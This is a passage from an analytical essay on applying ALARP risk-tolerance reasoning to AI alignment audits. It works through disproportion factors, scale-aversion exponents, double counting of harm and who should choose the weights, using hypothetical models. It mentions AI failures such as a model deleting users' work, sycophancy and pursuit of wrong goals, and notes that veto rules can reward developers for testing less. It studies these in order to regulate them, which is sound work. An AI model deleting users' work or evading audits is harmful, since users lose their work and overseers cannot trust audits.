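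Splitting one kind of failure into several can also make it count for more. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a study of how training data leads to misbehaviour, ran 100 automated audits for each of 15 kinds of failure and averaged the scores, so each kind made up about 7% of the average. If the researchers had divided one kind into three, with 100 audits each, its share would have risen to about 18% with no change in the model's behaviour.

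Whoever sets a limit also has to decide whether it covers a version, a model or everything a developer runs. Suppose the limit allows 0.2 incidents of B's size a year. B has one a year and fails. If the developer releases B as ten versions with a million sessions each, every version has 0.1 incidents a year and passes. Limits on expected harm and on the weighted sum have the same loophole.

An ALARP duty doesn't stop a developer from weakening the test by splitting a model into ten versions and assessing each alone. If a safeguard has a fixed cost, it then prevents a tenth of the harm for the same money, so it looks a tenth as worthwhile. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to consider the risk of a site as a whole. The equivalent for AI might be to assess a developer's models together. But a fixed limit for each developer would penalise companies for having more users,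 since a company with ten times as many users of the same model causes ten times the harm but probably brings much more benefit too.

Frequent new versions also make it expensive to assess each one from scratch. When a company builds another reactor of the same design, ONR may let it use the previous plant as a template, generally without reopening old ALARP arguments. The overall risk must be low, and the company must take account of what it has learned since. A new version of an AI model is seldom such a close copy. Further training can change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change, so an auditor has less reason to carry over an old verdict.

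Under a veto, more testing can make a model more likely to fail. B would almost certainly pass an audit of 3,000 sessions but would fail one of 30 million about 95% of the time, so a developer that wants to release B has a reason to test it less. Expected harm does not have this bias if the auditor calculates it properly. Clean sessions lower the estimate slightly and a severe act raises it sharply, but the estimate after testing, averaged over all possible results, equals the estimate before. The bias returns if the auditor assumes that a fault nobody has seen has a rate of zero, because an untested model then has an estimated harm of zero.

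The opposite assumption is that the fault is as frequent as the clean results allow. This rewards testing but is too harsh for small audits. After 3,000 clean sessions, it would assign even a harmless model an expected harm about 10,000 times B's, given the same exposure and severity.

Rules that focus on the worst events can give too little weight to mild harm on a huge scale. If A's harm grew a hundredfold, to a million units a year, a weighted sum with α = 2 would still make B 100 times as bad. A veto on catastrophic acts would not count A at all. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find the same problem in proposals for AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Some proposals cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and leave out sycophancy, which could amplify bias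 or cause psychological harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who would decide this.

### Proposals to apply ALARP to AI

ALARP has had supporters in AI policy for several years. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) suggested it as a "third way". The European Commission wanted developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the European Parliament preferred "as far as technically feasible". The paper objected that the Commission's approach would let a vague "state of the art" determine how much risk society bears. Under ALARP, people would have to discuss costs and benefits openly.

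*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written partly by HSE staff, works through a calculation comparing three ways of checking X-ray images of welds: a human inspector, an image classifier, and a hybrid in which the inspector looks again only when the classifier reports one of the two more serious defects.

In a test on 246 images, the classifier labelled 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. The researchers' cost assumptions imply that an unrepaired crack costs an average of about £49,000, so missing 3% of cracks costs about £1,500 per cracked weld. An inspector costs £350 per image, and the researchers assumed that inspectors make no mistakes. The inspector is therefore worth the money for a cracked weld, but most of the £350 is wasted when the weld is sound. If cracks were the only defect, the hybrid would be better than the inspector as long as more than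 87.2% of welds were sound.

Di Francesco and colleagues define risk as expected consequence and prefer the option that minimizes it. This is ALARP with a disproportion factor of 1 and no scale aversion, because one ruptured vessel counts the same as several leaks with the same total cost. Their problem is much easier than an alignment audit because the classifier has only four possible outputs, experts can check each one, and repair costs are known.

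Others want ALARP for catastrophic risks. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, a forum post by Zamalloa-Chion (2025), collects numerical safety targets for buildings, aircraft, reactors and other technologies, and concludes that the risk of an AI catastrophe should also be as low as reasonably practicable. He values abundant caution over perfectly calibrated estimates, and doesn't want AI companies to produce "clever arguments" that the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. But he doesn't say what sacrifice would be disproportionate. He assumes that humanity faces no threat that only superintelligence could avert, so he sees little harm in delay. Someone who expects AI to prevent many deaths would see much more harm in the same delay, and ALARP alone can't settle that disagreement.

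Feakins and colleagues propose ALARP for a different reason. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity, and therefore the risk, appears infinite. They suggest that the "risk owner", whoever is responsible for the system, could still release the model once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that makes it slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost is disproportionate. ALARP can therefore permit a release only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe or decided that following good practice is enough.

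With a finite value, however, ALARP can require very little spending on rare disasters. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Eliminating this risk for 25 years is worth about £9,300. Even with a factor of 10, the company would have to spend no more than about £93,000.

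### An ALARP calculation for B

ONR reduces the ALARP test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it do that? Suppose B's developer could keep a hidden copy of everything the model deletes for 30 days. This would prevent 90% of the harm and cost £4 million a year. If one unit of harm, an afternoon's lost work, is worth £100, the calculation is:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
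|---|---|---|
| B's expected harm a year | 1 × 10,000 × £100 | £1 million |
| Harm prevented a year | 90% of £1 million | £0.9 million |
| Cost divided by benefit | £4 million / £0.9 million | about 4.4 |
| Most the developer must spend, with a factor of 5 | 5 × £0.9 million | £4.5 million |

The developer has to add the copies if the factor is 5, but it could refuse to spend more than £1.8 million if the factor is 2.

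If the same safeguard would prevent 90% of A's harm, the figures for A are the same as for B, and A's developer has to add it too. The two cases differ only if the factor depends on the size of the event. With a factor of 2 for A and 10 for B, as in the warehouse and toxic cloud comparison, only B needs the safeguard. Using these two factors here is equivalent to using an exponent of about 1.17.

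The estimates for B are much less certain than the calculation suggests. HSE warns that inputs can easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. If B's rate were three times as high, the safeguard might prevent £2.7 million of harm a year, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. Unless a company has already used the extreme value, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than threefold is not a compelling reason to refuse a safeguard. B's developer would then need a ratio above 15, meaning a cost of more than £13.5 million a year, to make a convincing case against the copies.

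HSE's rules could mislead a developer when a safeguard burdens users. Suppose a filter costs £100,000 a year and prevents 90% of B's harm, but also wrongly blocks 10,000 sessions, and each blocked user loses an afternoon of work. Users lose 10,000 units of work to prevent 9,000 units of harm. HSE counts only costs that the duty holder bears, so the filter would appear to cost about a ninth of its benefit. But HSE also requires assessors to subtract any risk that a measure transfers to other people. An auditor who treated the blocked work the same way would reject the filter.

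### Counting the same harm twice

An auditor can build the same worry about B into the severity, the rate and the exponent. Suppose the auditor includes harm to the company's customers, which triples B's severity, uses a cautious figure of ten incidents a year because B's rate is uncertain, and then applies an exponent of 1.4. A's rate is well known and its incidents harm nobody else, so its figures don't change.

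| Step | B's incidents a year | Severity of each | B's score as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates of direct harm | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Add harm to customers | 1 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Use a cautious rate | 10 | 30,000 | 30 |
| Apply α = 1.4 | 10 | 30,000 | about 1,850 |

Each step may be reasonable alone. Whether they overlap depends on why the auditor chose the exponent. The tripled severity already covers the concern that large incidents harm people beyond the immediate victims, and the cautious rate already covers the concern that nobody can estimate rare events well. The exponent adds a new consideration only if the auditor chose it because they believe one large loss is worse in itself.

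The auditor can check what the exponent is a proxy for by asking what evidence would justify lowering it. It is a proxy for indirect harm if learning that most customers keep their own backups would justify a lower value, and for uncertainty if another million clean sessions would.

Even when the reasons for the steps don't overlap, their effects multiply. Tripling the severity triples expected harm, but with α = 1.4 it multiplies the weighted sum by about 4.7. HSE's checklist describes a similar effect in cost-benefit analysis. If a safety measure would save a company £100,000 in repairs after an accident, the company can normally subtract this from the cost of the measure. For some safety-related plant, HSE may want the saving listed as a benefit instead. The disproportion factor then applies to the saving, so with a factor of 10, £100,000 can justify £1 million of spending. HSE acknowledges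 that this can bias the analysis towards safety.

In its withdrawn guidance, HSE also described two ways to account for public reaction. In one circular, HSE told inspectors they generally needed to consider only societal risk, because it had already taken other public concerns into account when it designed the regulations. In the other, HSE wrote that one could regard societal concern as everything that goes into a judgment about gross disproportion. An inspector who followed the second description could demand more of a company because of public outrage that had already made the regulations stricter.

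Overstating B's harm makes A look better by comparison, which is a problem even for someone who welcomes the extra caution because audits miss so much. By the last row of the table, a version of A that did 1,000 times as much harm would still rank above B, although it would do more than 30 times as much harm as B even at the cautious rate. A developer choosing between the two by this ranking would release the more harmful model.

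To avoid this, the auditor can count each consideration in only one place. Indirect harm belongs in the severity, and uncertainty belongs in the average rate. Any remaining preference for avoiding large losses belongs in a separate weight, which one named person applies once.

### Who should choose the weight

The auditor may not be the right person to choose the weight, since it is a value judgment and the people who bear the risk have a stake in it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which examines what people can infer from AI tests, holds that decisions require "normative and institutional justification". Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to consult the public or panels of people with different interests. An auditor who builds α = 2 into a verdict chooses the weight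 for everyone without consulting them.

Regulators have limits of this kind too. ONR considers the wider public interest, but it doesn't weigh whether the country needs a power station to maintain its electricity supply, because it believes it has neither the authority nor the ability to judge this. The proposal by Feakins and colleagues likewise leaves it to the risk owner to decide whether to accept the risk that remains after all safeguards.

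An auditor could therefore report the curve and let whoever decides on release choose the weight. For B, the report might give an expected harm of 10,000 units a year, almost all of it from about one incident a year that nobody can undo without a backup. It might add that the rate could be ten times higher. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards don't require a single value, and that a single score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is.

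This separation is weaker when a developer audits its own model and then decides whether to release it. It still has some use, since outsiders can see whether the developer withheld a model because of the estimate or the weight.

The main reply to this proposal is that a verdict without an explicit weight still has an implicit one. Adding up expected harm sets α = 1. Common scoring methods contain other weights that are harder to notice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a judge model scores each test conversation from 1 to 10 for the worst behaviour anywhere in it, so one dangerous answer can count as much as ten in the same conversation.

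Averaging over conversations gives a single severe failure very little weight. *Alignment Forecasting* reports average scores for five versions of a model, each based on 1,500 audits, and they range from 2.82 to 3.04. If one of those audits had gone from the best possible score to the worst, that version's average would have changed by only 0.006.

Suppose the scores in such an average are 1 for a harmless session, 3 for one of A's incidents and 10 for B's incident. Over a year's use, A's average is 0.002 above the minimum and B's is 0.0000009 above it. A looks about 2,200 times as bad as B, although their expected harm is equal. A weighted sum with an exponent of about 0.16 would give the same result, so an auditor could in effect end up using that exponent without having thought about scale aversion.

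*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for a related problem in AI judges, which fill the gap themselves when the written instructions leave a trade-off open. The paper separates whether a verdict follows the instructions from whether it matches the opinion of the person the judge is meant to represent. It also lets the judge defer instead of deciding. Stating some trade-offs in advance led to more decisions, but also to a higher risk of disagreement with that person. An auditor who publishes an exponent makes that choice visible, but may still have picked an exponent that the public would reject.

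The reply shows that auditors can't avoid value judgments altogether, but it doesn't justify choosing any exponent they like. Expected harm is at least a practical default, because splitting an incident into several smaller ones doesn't change the total.

An auditor can also report the exponent at which the result changes. Suppose further training makes B's incident ten times rarer, so that its expected harm falls to 1,000 units a year while A's stays at 10,000. B is then worse than A only if 10,000^(α−1) is greater than 10, so the exponent α must be above 1.25. If B's incident becomes 100 times rarer instead, α must be above 1.5. The auditor can report this threshold without choosing an exponent, and the decision-maker then has to say whether theirs is above or below it.
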